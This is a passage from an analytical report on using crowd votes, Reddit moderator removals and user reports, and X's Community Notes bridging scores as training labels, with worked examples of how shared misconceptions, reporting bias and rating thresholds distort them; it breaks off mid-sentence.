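The calculation assumes that voters err independently, which they don't when they share a misconception. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time on average. On 80% of questions, each has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20%, a common misconception lowers that chance to 20%. A majority of 101 voters will be right on practically all of the first kind and wrong on practically all of the second. Its overall accuracy is therefore 80%, instead of the 97.9% calculated for independent errors, and adding voters won't improve it. Practically all the accurate minority views are on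 the second kind of question, where the vote counts look just as decisive as on the first.

Visible votes cause a different problem. If the first three people vote independently and the other 98 copy their majority, the final count may be lopsided, but it is right only 64.8% of the time. Real voters don't always copy the majority, though the herding experiments on Reddit show that early votes can matter.

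The fact-checking experiments came closer to Condorcet's conditions than Stack Overflow voting does. Allen and colleagues did not let participants choose their articles, and asked them directly about accuracy. Because the groups were politically balanced, partisan errors tended to cancel out. Stack Overflow users choose what to vote on, can see the score, and often share the same gaps in their knowledge of security, which political balance would not correct. Allen and colleagues also note that the two American parties are roughly equal in size, and warn that elsewhere a majority might endorse falsehoods about a marginalised group.

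Even a well-designed crowd can share a bias. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people are better at recognising false news than true news. If most raters are too sceptical of the same true story, averaging their ratings will not correct the error.

Stein, Frey and van de Rijt (2023), in *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, tested whether seeing earlier ratings made people more accurate. They put 4,000 people into 80 groups, each half liberal and half conservative, to judge 20 political statements with known answers, one after another. Participants who could not see earlier ratings were right 64.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68.5% when participants could see earlier ratings and liberals alternated with conservatives.

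Accuracy depended heavily on who voted first. When liberals were the first to rate false statements that suited liberals, the group's accuracy fell from 50.1% to 42.1%. The equivalent fall for conservatives was from 60.6% to 55.7%. For true statements, accuracy improved when sympathetic raters went first. This voting order is probably closer to what happens on a forum where like-minded people see a post first.

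Stein and colleagues left out any statement that most people got wrong when rating independently. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it excluded the cases in which the accurate view was in the minority. Their simulation predicts that visible ratings would make even a mixed group less accurate on such statements.

### The surprisingly popular method

Asking each person a second question can sometimes recover an accurate minority answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

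One of their test questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it's Philadelphia because that city is large and historically important. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* explains that people who wrongly answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Many who knew the right answer also expected most others to get it wrong. Almost everybody therefore predicted a very high share of yes answers. The actual share was lower, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer.

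*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) includes an example whose numbers can be used to work through the method for Philadelphia. Suppose that 80% of people would have evidence pointing to yes if the city were the capital, and 70% would if it were not. Suppose also that everyone knows these two figures and initially considers both cases equally likely.

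Someone whose evidence points to yes calculates a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53.3%, that Philadelphia is the capital, and votes yes. They expect 0.533 × 80% + 0.467 × 70%, or 75.3%, of people to vote yes. Someone whose evidence points to no calculates a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, votes no, and expects 74% of people to vote yes.

| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
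|---|---|---|
| Actual share voting yes | 70% | 80% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| Majority answer | Yes (wrong) | Yes (right) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (right) | Yes (right) |

Each prediction is a blend of the two possible results, 70% and 80%, so it falls between them. The actual result is one or the other, so if it is below the average prediction, the true answer is no. The method can also side with the majority, as the right-hand column shows. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, more people said yes than the group had predicted, and yes was correct.

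Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, a useful gain that still leaves most of the errors. Real people are not perfect at calculating probabilities, and the method needs them to know something about what others think. If everyone guesses a 50–50 split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer.

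Organised voters could also exploit this method. *Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (2021) argues that a bloc which always gives the same answer distorts it less than it distorts a plurality vote. That makes sense if other people know about the bloc and allow for it in their predictions, but a bloc can also lie about its own predictions. Suppose five people join 100 honest people from the left-hand column above, and all five vote yes and predict that nobody else will. The share of yes votes rises to 71.4% and the average prediction falls to just under that, so the method picks the wrong answer. Five people are enough in this example, although MIT News describes such sabotage as very hard to carry out. Using the median prediction instead of the average would make it harder.

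### Why vote logs are not enough

A Reddit or Stack Overflow vote log contains only the answers to the first question. Suppose 70% of voters chose yes. In the Philadelphia example, the right answer is no, because 80% would have voted yes if yes were true. On another question, people might vote yes 70% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The right answer would then be yes, even though the log would be identical. McCoy and Prelec cite their earlier proof that it is impossible to tell from votes alone which case applies, even if everyone reasons perfectly and states how confident they are.

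A developer can't easily collect the missing predictions afterwards, because both sites show users the current score, and anyone asked to predict the vote could read it off. The developer would need to ask both questions of new participants who had not seen the scores. This takes more work for threads with many answers, because the original method requires a predicted share for every option. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) presents a simpler version, in which people predict only the group's favourite or its ranking.

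Security advice looks like a good candidate for such a test. A programmer who knows why accepting every certificate is dangerous probably also knows that most people will upvote code that does it.

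## Reddit removals and user reports used as labels

A Reddit score combines the opinions of everyone who voted, while a removal usually records one moderator's opinion, often about a comment that somebody chose to report. Removals are still plentiful, with moderators taking down more than 204 million posts in the first half of 2025, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026).

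### How a comment gets its label

Most comments appear on Reddit before any person has reviewed them. Users report some of them, and AutoModerator, a bot that follows preset rules, removes others. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022), human moderators on large platforms tend to look at content only after users have flagged it. Reddit's moderators also choose which cases in the queue to open, and whoever opens a case normally decides it alone. In *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a moderator of r/changemyview says the rest of the team is rarely even aware of a decision.

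Developers who train a classifier on Reddit removals usually treat every comment that stayed up as acceptable. But a comment gets a human judgement only if a moderator reviews it, so some of the comments labelled acceptable were never judged.

Park and colleagues estimated how many rule-breaking comments moderators leave up in 97 popular subreddits. Their classifiers picked out suspicious comments, and people then checked a sample against eight norms that most of Reddit shares. About 6% of comments from 2016 and early 2017 broke one of the norms, and moderators had removed only about 1 in 20 of those. In December 2020, about 4% broke a norm, and moderators had removed about 1 in 10 of those. A training set that used removals as labels would therefore have labeled the great majority of rule-breaking comments acceptable. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) also found benign comments that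 moderators had removed, as well as highly offensive ones they had left up.

If these gaps were random, they would mainly make a classifier less confident. They do more damage when users report some people more readily than others.

### When users report one side twice as often

Suppose two political sides each post 10,000 comments on a forum, and 500 comments from each side contain an insult that breaks the rules. Users report 100 of side A's insulting comments and 200 of side B's. The moderators are perfectly fair and remove all 300.

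A developer trains a classifier on these 300 removed comments and, for balance, on 300 randomly chosen from the 19,700 that stayed up. About 151 of the second 300 come from side A and 149 from side B. Removed comments therefore make up 40% of side A's comments in the training data (100 of 251) and 57% of side B's (200 of 349).

A classifier that recognises insults perfectly would still score clear insults from either side above 90%. But with sarcasm, slang and other comments that are hard to interpret, it may be able to tell which side wrote a comment but not whether the comment is insulting. Its best estimate is then 40% for side A and 57% for side B. With a cut-off of 50%, it would remove side B's unclear comments and keep side A's, although the two sides behaved identically. Testing the classifier on other comments from the same forum wouldn't expose the problem, because moderators there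 did remove more of side B's comments.

Individual bias alone probably doesn't produce a twofold gap, since the largest gap in the flagging experiments by Enock, Margetts and Bright was 63%. Organised reporting can produce much larger gaps. In 2014, one person reported several hundred Facebook accounts as fake, many of them belonging to drag queens who used their stage names. Facebook suspended people and later apologised. In December 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed false complaints against activists and other government critics to get them taken off the platform.

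A reporting campaign can distort the labels without making any false complaints. Suppose side B's opponents organise and report all 500 of its insulting comments. Every report is correct and every removal is justified, but the gap in the training data widens.

| | Users report B twice as often | Opponents report all of B's insults |
|---|---|---|
| Side A's comments removed | 100 | 100 |
| Side B's comments removed | 200 | 500 |
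| Removals as a share of A's training comments | 40% | 25% |
| Removals as a share of B's training comments | 57% | 63% |

Developers who train directly on user reports are more exposed to false reports than those who train on moderators' removals, because no moderator has thrown the false ones out. Requiring a minimum number of reports, as *TrollSpot* does, guards against accidental clicks, but a coordinated reporting campaign can easily exceed that number.

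### What moderators removed from 100 subreddits

When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit replaces the text with a "removed" tag, so researchers have to save comments before that happens. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) describes a program that stored comments as users posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. It collected 4.6 million removed comments from May 2016 to March 2017.

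They discarded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators had told them that such replies are sometimes removed automatically, regardless of content. After they also dropped AutoModerator's warnings and subreddits that were not in English or had too few removals, 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits remained. The data don't include the moderators' reasons for removing comments.

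To find out what the forums had in common, the researchers trained 100 classifiers, one per subreddit. Each was trained on its own forum's removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. The researchers then ran the removed comments through all 100 classifiers. In effect, each classifier predicted whether its forum would have removed a given comment. If at least 85 classifiers predicted removal, the comment counted as breaking a "macro norm", one that most of Reddit enforces. Software grouped these comments into ten topics by vocabulary. Three people then read ten typical comments from each topic and named the norm the comments seemed to break.

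This gave eight norms. Five cover misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, pornographic links, and name-calling or telling people they are too sensitive. The sixth covers attacks on Reddit or its forums, and the seventh covers abuse or criticism of moderators. The eighth is against "opposing political views around Donald Trump", which could mean support or criticism depending on the subreddit.

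There is only weak evidence that the eighth norm suppresses dissent, although it sounds as if it does. A comment that favours Trump can't be dissent on both a pro-Trump forum and an anti-Trump one, yet at least 85 classifiers agreed on the same comments. Their agreement probably reflects the comments' subject or tone rather than the side the writer took. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert suggest that moderators removed these comments to keep discussions on topic.

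Later work on the same removals fits that explanation. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained a classifier for each forum that can estimate the probability of removal from a single word or phrase. "Trump" averaged 0.79 across forums, with 1.00 on r/Games and 0.93 on r/history, but 0.58 on r/politics, where Trump was on topic. Park and colleagues, who reused the eight norms, renamed this one "inflammatory political claims". Their example calls another user a troll and "a lost trumpkin", which is more an insult than a political view. They also found that moderators were less likely to remove such comments than those with most other kinds of violation.

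The norm study shows that comments about Trump were among those that classifiers for most large forums would remove. It doesn't show that moderators removed polite or accurate ones. The researchers looked for norms only among removed comments, so they could not tell what share of polite comments about Trump stayed up.

A classifier can do harm even when the moderators were fair. On r/politics, the word "Russian" had a score of 0.96 because users kept accusing each other of being Russian spies. An accurate comment about Russian foreign policy contains the same word. A classifier that reads the whole comment can use the context, but much of what it learns is vocabulary. When Kim, Beniwal and colleagues limited their classifiers to three words at a time, the classifiers still ranked the removed comment above the one that stayed up in 83% of pairs, compared with 90% for a standard classifier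 that read everything.

The norm against criticising moderators looks more worrying, since moderators have an interest in removing complaints about themselves. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that such removals are rare, with the average community removing 102 posts or comments that didn't mention moderators for every one that did. But this ratio doesn't show what share of complaints moderators remove, because most comments never mention moderators.

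These removals are also old, and they cover an unusual period that included the 2016 presidential election. r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump subreddit that no longer exists, had the most removals. Repeating the work has become harder. Baker and Kadiyala (2026) explain in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* that Pushshift, the archive many researchers relied on, closed to the public in 2023 and later reopened only to moderators, for their own communities. Reddit asks researchers not to share removed content publicly or train models on its data without permission. Baker and Kadiyala have released software for collecting new data, but it can't recover what moderators removed before someone started recording. Reddit can still train on its own logs, and outsiders have few ways to check what its models learn from them.

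### Moderators' political leanings

Some moderators remove opponents openly. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues report in *Censoring Political Opposition Online* that before the 2016 election, the moderators of a large community of Trump supporters deleted the accounts of more than 2,000 Trump critics. A developer could leave a forum like that out of the training data. Moderators who are slightly quicker to remove comments they disagree with are harder to deal with.

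*Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) studied removed Reddit comments from 1.2 million users and estimated political leanings with language and network analysis. It found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, reports that the data came from the local subreddits of over a hundred independent communities. Huang told Godfrey that the bias is not limited to one side.

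Huang and colleagues also estimated how a removal affects the commenter, using matching, which compares people who are similar in other respects. After a removal, commenters posted less political content on the same forum. In a simulation, biased removals made forums more politically uniform.

The abstract reports that the bias is statistically significant but doesn't give its size, and with data on so many users even a small difference could be significant. Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, reports that on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. Moderators were slightly further left than users on average, but these figures don't measure how much more often they removed comments from the other side.

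If moderators share their forum's politics, users may report the moderators' political opponents more often. Moderators would then remove more of those opponents' comments even if they judged every case fairly. People who post on a hostile forum may also be ruder. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, published by Tech Policy Press, makes a similar point about a study in *Nature*. The study found that platforms such as Facebook and X sanctioned conservatives more often than liberals, but that gap doesn't prove the platforms were biased.

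Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments avoid both problems because the researchers chose which comments each participant saw. In the first, American participants gave their views on abortion. Two weeks later, 223 of them did a seemingly unrelated task, helping to moderate a new blog that had received complaints about inappropriate comments. They read 15 pro-choice comments, 15 pro-life comments and 10 on other subjects, and were told that the administrator would delete whatever they flagged. In this and two further studies, one of them about gun rights, people deleted comments from the other side more often than comments from their own, even when the opposing comments were courteous. The effect was stronger in people who saw the cause as part of their identity.

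These participants were paid online workers who had no colleagues to answer to and no forum to run, so real moderators may be more careful. But the experiments make it more plausible that moderators themselves cause at least part of the pattern on Reddit.

None of this work checked whether the removed comments were accurate. The nearest evidence comes from Facebook, which relies more on paid moderators and software. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts from news pages around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Pages known for misinformation accounted for 66.1% of engagement with removed posts, but only 28.2% of engagement with posts that stayed up. They had higher removal rates than other pages within every political group from far left to far right, so removals were related to the reliability of the source. But among the pages not known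 for misinformation, the far left and far right had the highest removal rates. This is roughly consistent with moderation penalising some accurate minority views, although those pages may have broken other rules more often.

### What a single decision leaves out

Fair moderators also disagree with each other. Koshy and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which moderators reviewed comments from large discussion forums. Two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 23% of the time in one study and 13% in the other (the introduction to *Venire* gives 16%). Their judgements differed from what had happened to the comment 28% and 26% of the time. If that is typical, about a quarter of the labels from such forums might have been different if another moderator had handled the case, and these labels can't be identified from the log.

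Venire is a system for finding those cases. Its model predicts how a given moderator would rule on a comment. By repeating this for the whole team, it can estimate whether they would disagree. It can learn each moderator's habits from the comments they have handled, so it doesn't need two decisions on the same comment. Venire recommends a panel when it predicts a split, or predicts that most of the team would disagree with the moderator who opened the case. Several moderators then vote without seeing how the others have voted, and the majority decides.

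Koshy and colleagues first simulated this on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of the five. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel worked about as well as sending all of them. They then hired 34 people to apply r/changemyview's rule against rudeness, and collected only one judgement per training comment, as in a real log. This time about 60% of comments had to go to a panel.

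Panels would help moderators apply rules evenly, but they are less useful for protecting dissent. Venire's standard of success is agreement with the majority. If one moderator correctly sees that an unpopular comment breaks no rule and two others disagree, the panel still removes it. For a developer, the main benefit would be a record of the votes, which distinguishes a 2–1 removal from a 3–0 one.

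In a trial with six moderators, one said they were more reluctant to remove a comment they disagreed with, and would send it to a panel to keep their own bias out of the decision. Some moderators may therefore lean the opposite way from Ashokkumar and colleagues' participants, who were more likely to remove comments they disagreed with. The trial used a copy of a moderation queue, so it is unclear how often busy volunteers would send comments to a panel. Panels also don't help with comments that nobody reports.

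### Dialect bias in toxicity classifiers

A well-known case of a classifier learning its labellers' prejudices involves dialect rather than opinion. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators in widely used hate-speech datasets had often marked tweets in African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as they were tweets by others. New annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

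According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of later research, conservatives were more likely to label posts in the dialect as offensive, and in that research they also tended to hold racist beliefs. The summary adds that better data can't fully solve the problem, because language keeps changing and the models introduce their own errors. With other classifiers, merely mentioning a group could raise the score. Park and colleagues cite an early test of Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, in which the single word "Arabs" scored 63% and "I love fuhrer" scored 3%.

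These labels came mostly from hired annotators, and the scores are from old systems. But as in the example with sides A and B, the classifier treats a sign of who is speaking as evidence of misconduct. Dialect doesn't affect whether a claim is true, so a classifier that penalises a dialect will also penalise accurate claims written in it.

### Removals that protect minorities

A developer who ignored removals because of these biases would also lose many examples of racist and homophobic abuse. Park and colleagues found that bigotry was among the violations moderators were most likely to remove. Since moderators caught so few violations overall, people from minorities may have suffered more from abuse that moderators missed than from unjustified removals, because abuse can silence people as effectively as a moderator can.

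Even so, the people who most need this protection may also have more of their own posts removed. The University of Michigan's *Moderating online content increases accountability, but can harm some platform users* (2022) notes that platforms remove a disproportionate amount of content from marginalised users.

Removals also change what people write next. The research that Alsup describes found that users broke fewer rules and posted better content after a removal, while Huang and colleagues found that they posted less about politics. Fewer violations and better posts are welcome, but a drop in political posts may not be. If a log records only "removed", a developer can't tell which removals led to which effect.

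Sorting removals by type would help. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert published more than 40,000 removed comments, labelled by the norm each probably broke. A developer could train on the slurs and personal attacks and leave out the comments about Trump or the moderators. Software assigned the labels from the comments' vocabulary, so some are certainly wrong. The developer would need to read a sample before relying on them.

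## How Community Notes scores agreement between opposed raters

Contributors to Community Notes rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays a note to the public only if people who usually disagree approve of it. The system therefore discounts support that comes mainly from one group, whereas a high score on Reddit may only show that the largest group on a forum liked a comment.

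Community Notes is the best-known example of bridging-based ranking. Another is Polis, an online tool for public consultations, which sorts participants into groups by how they vote and promotes statements that get support across the groups. Community Notes gives each contributor a position on a scale rather than putting them in a fixed group, and looks for agreement between people at different points on the scale.

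### The change of rule in 2022

The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter, and at first simply counted ratings. A note was rated helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive and not helpful if at most 29% were, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. A group that supplied 84% of a note's ratings could therefore publish it without anyone else's support, and a group that supplied 71% could get it marked as not helpful. This mattered because contributors tended to approve notes by political allies and reject notes by opponents.

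On 28 February 2022, Twitter switched to a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give it as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and rater leniency is how far one rater departs from that. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a scale with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the overall mean, rater leniency and viewpoints, and X uses it as the note's score.

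The system infers the viewpoint of each contributor and note from the ratings alone, by searching for the numbers that best predict those ratings. Contributors who rate the same notes the same way get similar viewpoint numbers, and those who regularly disagree get numbers that are far apart.

The search also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the mean, leniency and intercepts (0.15) as for the viewpoints (0.03). Viewpoints therefore explain as much of the ratings as possible. A note gets a high intercept only if people like it more than their viewpoints would predict.

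X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower is rated "not helpful". Every note starts as "needs more ratings" and keeps that status if its intercept falls between these thresholds. The model leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings, people who have rated fewer than ten notes, and people whose ratings too often didn't match a note's eventual status. X has since added other scoring models, including one in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so some notes now appear without reaching the 0.40 threshold.

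### Two camps and three notes

A small example, leaving out the penalty, shows how a majority fares under the formula. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient, so leniency is zero. Suppose also that raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that the +1 camp supplies 70% of the ratings on every note.

Everyone in the larger camp finds the first note helpful and nobody in the smaller camp does. The formula matches these ratings exactly if

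0.2 + intercept + note viewpoint = 1 (larger camp)

0.2 + intercept − note viewpoint = 0 (smaller camp)

Adding the two lines gives 0.4 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.3 and the note viewpoint is 0.5. For a second note that only the smaller camp likes, the 1 and the 0 swap, so the viewpoint becomes −0.5 and the intercept stays at 0.3. A third note appeals to 60% of each camp, so its average rating is 0.6 in both. Its viewpoint is therefore zero, and its intercept is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4.

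| Who finds the note helpful | Positive ratings overall | Note intercept | Note viewpoint | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 70% camp | 70% | 0.3 | +0.5 | No |
| Only the 30% camp | 30% | 0.3 | −0.5 | No |
| 60% of each camp | 60% | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |

Bridging removes the majority's numerical advantage because the equations don't include the size of each camp. If the larger camp supplied 90% of the ratings, its favourite note would have passed the old 84% rule, but the note's intercept would still be 0.3.

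Community Notes does not publish an accurate note that one side rejects. If the larger camp of raters dislikes an accurate note because it corrects one of their own politicians, the note stays hidden, just as it would if it were false. An accurate note that only the larger camp accepts stays hidden too. The minority does benefit, because the majority can no longer publish a mistaken note just by outvoting them.

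The two camps can support a note at different rates. In this example the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.2, so an average of 60% is enough. An accurate note that everyone in one camp supports needs the support of 20% of the other camp. If only 80% of the first camp supports it, it needs 40% of the other.

### Why good notes wait for ratings

The penalty on intercepts makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, expresses the effect as

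note intercept = average rating above baseline × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the baseline is the rating the model predicts from the overall mean, rater leniency and the two viewpoints, without the intercept. The penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings at the baseline to every note. A note whose ratings average 0.5 above the baseline scores 0.398 with 35 ratings and 0.4003 with 36, so it needs 36 to pass.

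In the two-camp example, the baseline for a note that both camps like equally is 0.2. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Approval in each camp | Average above baseline | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | No number is enough |
| 65% | 0.45 | 72 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 36 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 18 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 9 |

The note that barely passed without the penalty can never pass with it. A note with 65% approval needs eight times as many ratings as one that everybody likes.

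The penalty is sensible because five early ratings may be a fluke or come from five friends. But as a side effect, a favourable rating can lower a note's score. Suppose the note that has just passed with 36 ratings receives one more "helpful" rating. If the rater is very lenient or shares the note's viewpoint, that rating may be only 0.2 above baseline. With everything else unchanged, the intercept then drops from 0.400 to 0.396 and the note no longer qualifies.

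Many notes never get the ratings they need and stay at "Needs more ratings" permanently. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and found 529,847 notes that had failed only on the intercept. About a third of them (178,783) would eventually have passed if further ratings had resembled their existing ones. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

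This affects small language communities most. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that the typical note in Greek script had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes in general, and that X published 7.8% of the Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7%, so the gap came from having too few people to rate Greek notes, not from the rule treating them more harshly.

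### Contributors before and after the change

A scoring rule may also change how people rate, since it changes which ratings have an effect. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, applying the new formula to both periods. Before the switch, contributors' viewpoints formed two separate peaks. Afterwards, the peaks for both contributors and notes became less distinct.

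They also mapped who rated whose notes positively or negatively. Their alignment measure is 1 if contributors split perfectly into two hostile camps and 0 if they split no better than they would with the positive and negative ratings shuffled at random. Alignment fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the negative share of relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors therefore disapproved of each other's notes more often but divided less neatly into two camps.

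It's hard to know how much of this the new rule caused, because there was no comparison group and the number of people rating notes roughly doubled. The changes in viewpoint also appeared among people who rated in both periods, so newcomers are a less likely explanation. But the switch came four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and a new subject can change who agrees with whom even if the scoring rule stays the same.

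Evidence that notes improved is weak. Bertani and colleagues had ten people judge each of 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Because the researchers drew the notes at random, regardless of status, even a clear difference would have shown that contributors were writing better notes, not that the formula was better at choosing them.

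### Few notes appear, and they appear late

About one in ten notes on X is shown to the public. The share was 10.0% in data from November 2022 to July 2024. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.5% for a sample of 1.8 million notes. Meta, which adopted X's published algorithm in 2025, displayed 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte.

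Estimates of the delay differ widely. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, review other work that puts the average at 15 or 24 hours. The studies cover different periods and posts, and a few very late notes can raise an average. Even 15 hours is slow, because by then a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

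Some notes are wrong or badly written. Others argue that a post needs no correction, and X never displays those. Several contributors may also write notes on the same post. A low publication rate therefore doesn't mean that X hides nine accurate notes for every one it shows.

The differences between subjects are more revealing. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword and calculated the share that X had published:

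| Subject | Notes | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11,640 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

A note about a scam is about four times as likely to appear as one about immigration or Gaza. The keywords used to sort notes by topic were mostly English and matched only 21% of notes, but better sorting probably wouldn't reverse the pattern. Nearly everyone dislikes being cheated, so warnings about fraud rarely divide people by viewpoint.

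This still doesn't show that X hides accurate notes, because notes on divisive subjects could be lower quality. The closest evidence comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it found that the public never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Unlike most research on Community Notes, this finding considers both whether notes were accurate and whether they were shown. But it doesn't separate the notes that failed because one camp rejected them from those that had too few ratings.

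### Notes that disappear after display

X recalculates a note's score as new ratings arrive and locks its status two weeks after the note is written. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that of 43,782 notes X displayed from late 2022 to mid-2024, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Compared with notes on other subjects, the odds of disappearing were about 17% higher for notes on health posts, 18% higher for notes on political posts and 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes on posts by verified users and by accounts with many followers were also more likely to disappear.

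Many more people see a note once it is displayed. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before and after each note appeared. After display, new ratings arrived 90% faster for notes that later disappeared and 17% faster for notes that lasted. Oddly, the balance of ratings also became more favourable, and more so for the notes that later disappeared.

The formula explains this. Much of the new support came from people who had tended to rate notes the way the note's author did, and the model attributes such support mainly to viewpoint. People who had tended to rate the opposite way became more negative. They supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours, but a note needs their approval to show agreement across viewpoints.

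When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings these opponents gave after a note was displayed, the notes that had disappeared scored higher. They conclude that notes disappear mostly because of polarised or strategic rating rather than poor quality. The test doesn't establish this, because removing critics' ratings will usually raise a note's score whether or not the critics are right, and nobody checked the notes for accuracy.

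A better clue is that opponents turned against notes citing high-quality sources, which we wouldn't expect if they were mainly weeding out bad notes. Some of the pressure may also be organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its followers to rate the note down.

### A second axis of disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues used a single number to represent the viewpoint of each rater and note. The pilot data had only 7,088 usable notes, so adding a second number risked fitting chance patterns, and it hardly improved predictions. They expected to add more numbers as the programme grew, but X's models still use one.

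Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint is enough. Using a set of 55.7 million ratings, they fitted the formula with different numbers of viewpoints and checked how well each version predicted ratings held back from the fitting. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoints, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second viewpoint therefore captures a real pattern, but a third adds almost nothing.

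The first axis mostly separates left from right. The paper interprets the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest from that axis's centre. This is a guess based on the notes' subject matter, as the paper has no measure of how much any rater trusted institutions.

They checked whether the second axis was more than a label for COVID and Ukraine. They estimated raters' positions from other subjects alone, then used them to predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes. The second number improved these predictions more than the first did. People seem to carry a second kind of disagreement from one subject to another, although the test could not confirm that it was the same axis found in the full data.

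To see how this affects publication, Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. They split these notes into fifths by how much they divided raters on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the least divisive fifth and 11.7% of the most divisive. An accurate note about a vaccine might stay hidden because people who distrust health agencies reject it, even if both Democrats and Republicans find it helpful.

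To publish such notes, X would need to change its rule for publishing notes as well as add a second viewpoint axis to the formula. The notes' intercepts were about equally low in the one-axis and two-axis versions, though some of the notes may really be less helpful. Requiring agreement across both axes would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement across either one would publish more, including notes that left and right both accept but people who distrust institutions don't.

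### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes keeping X's estimates of raters but replacing the note intercept with a comparison between each new note and notes that X has already published. For each note, the method records four figures for each side of the viewpoint scale: strength of support, strength of opposition, number of ratings, and number of ratings from people far from the centre. It measures support and opposition relative to each rater's usual leniency and caps them so that no single account has too much influence.

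The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

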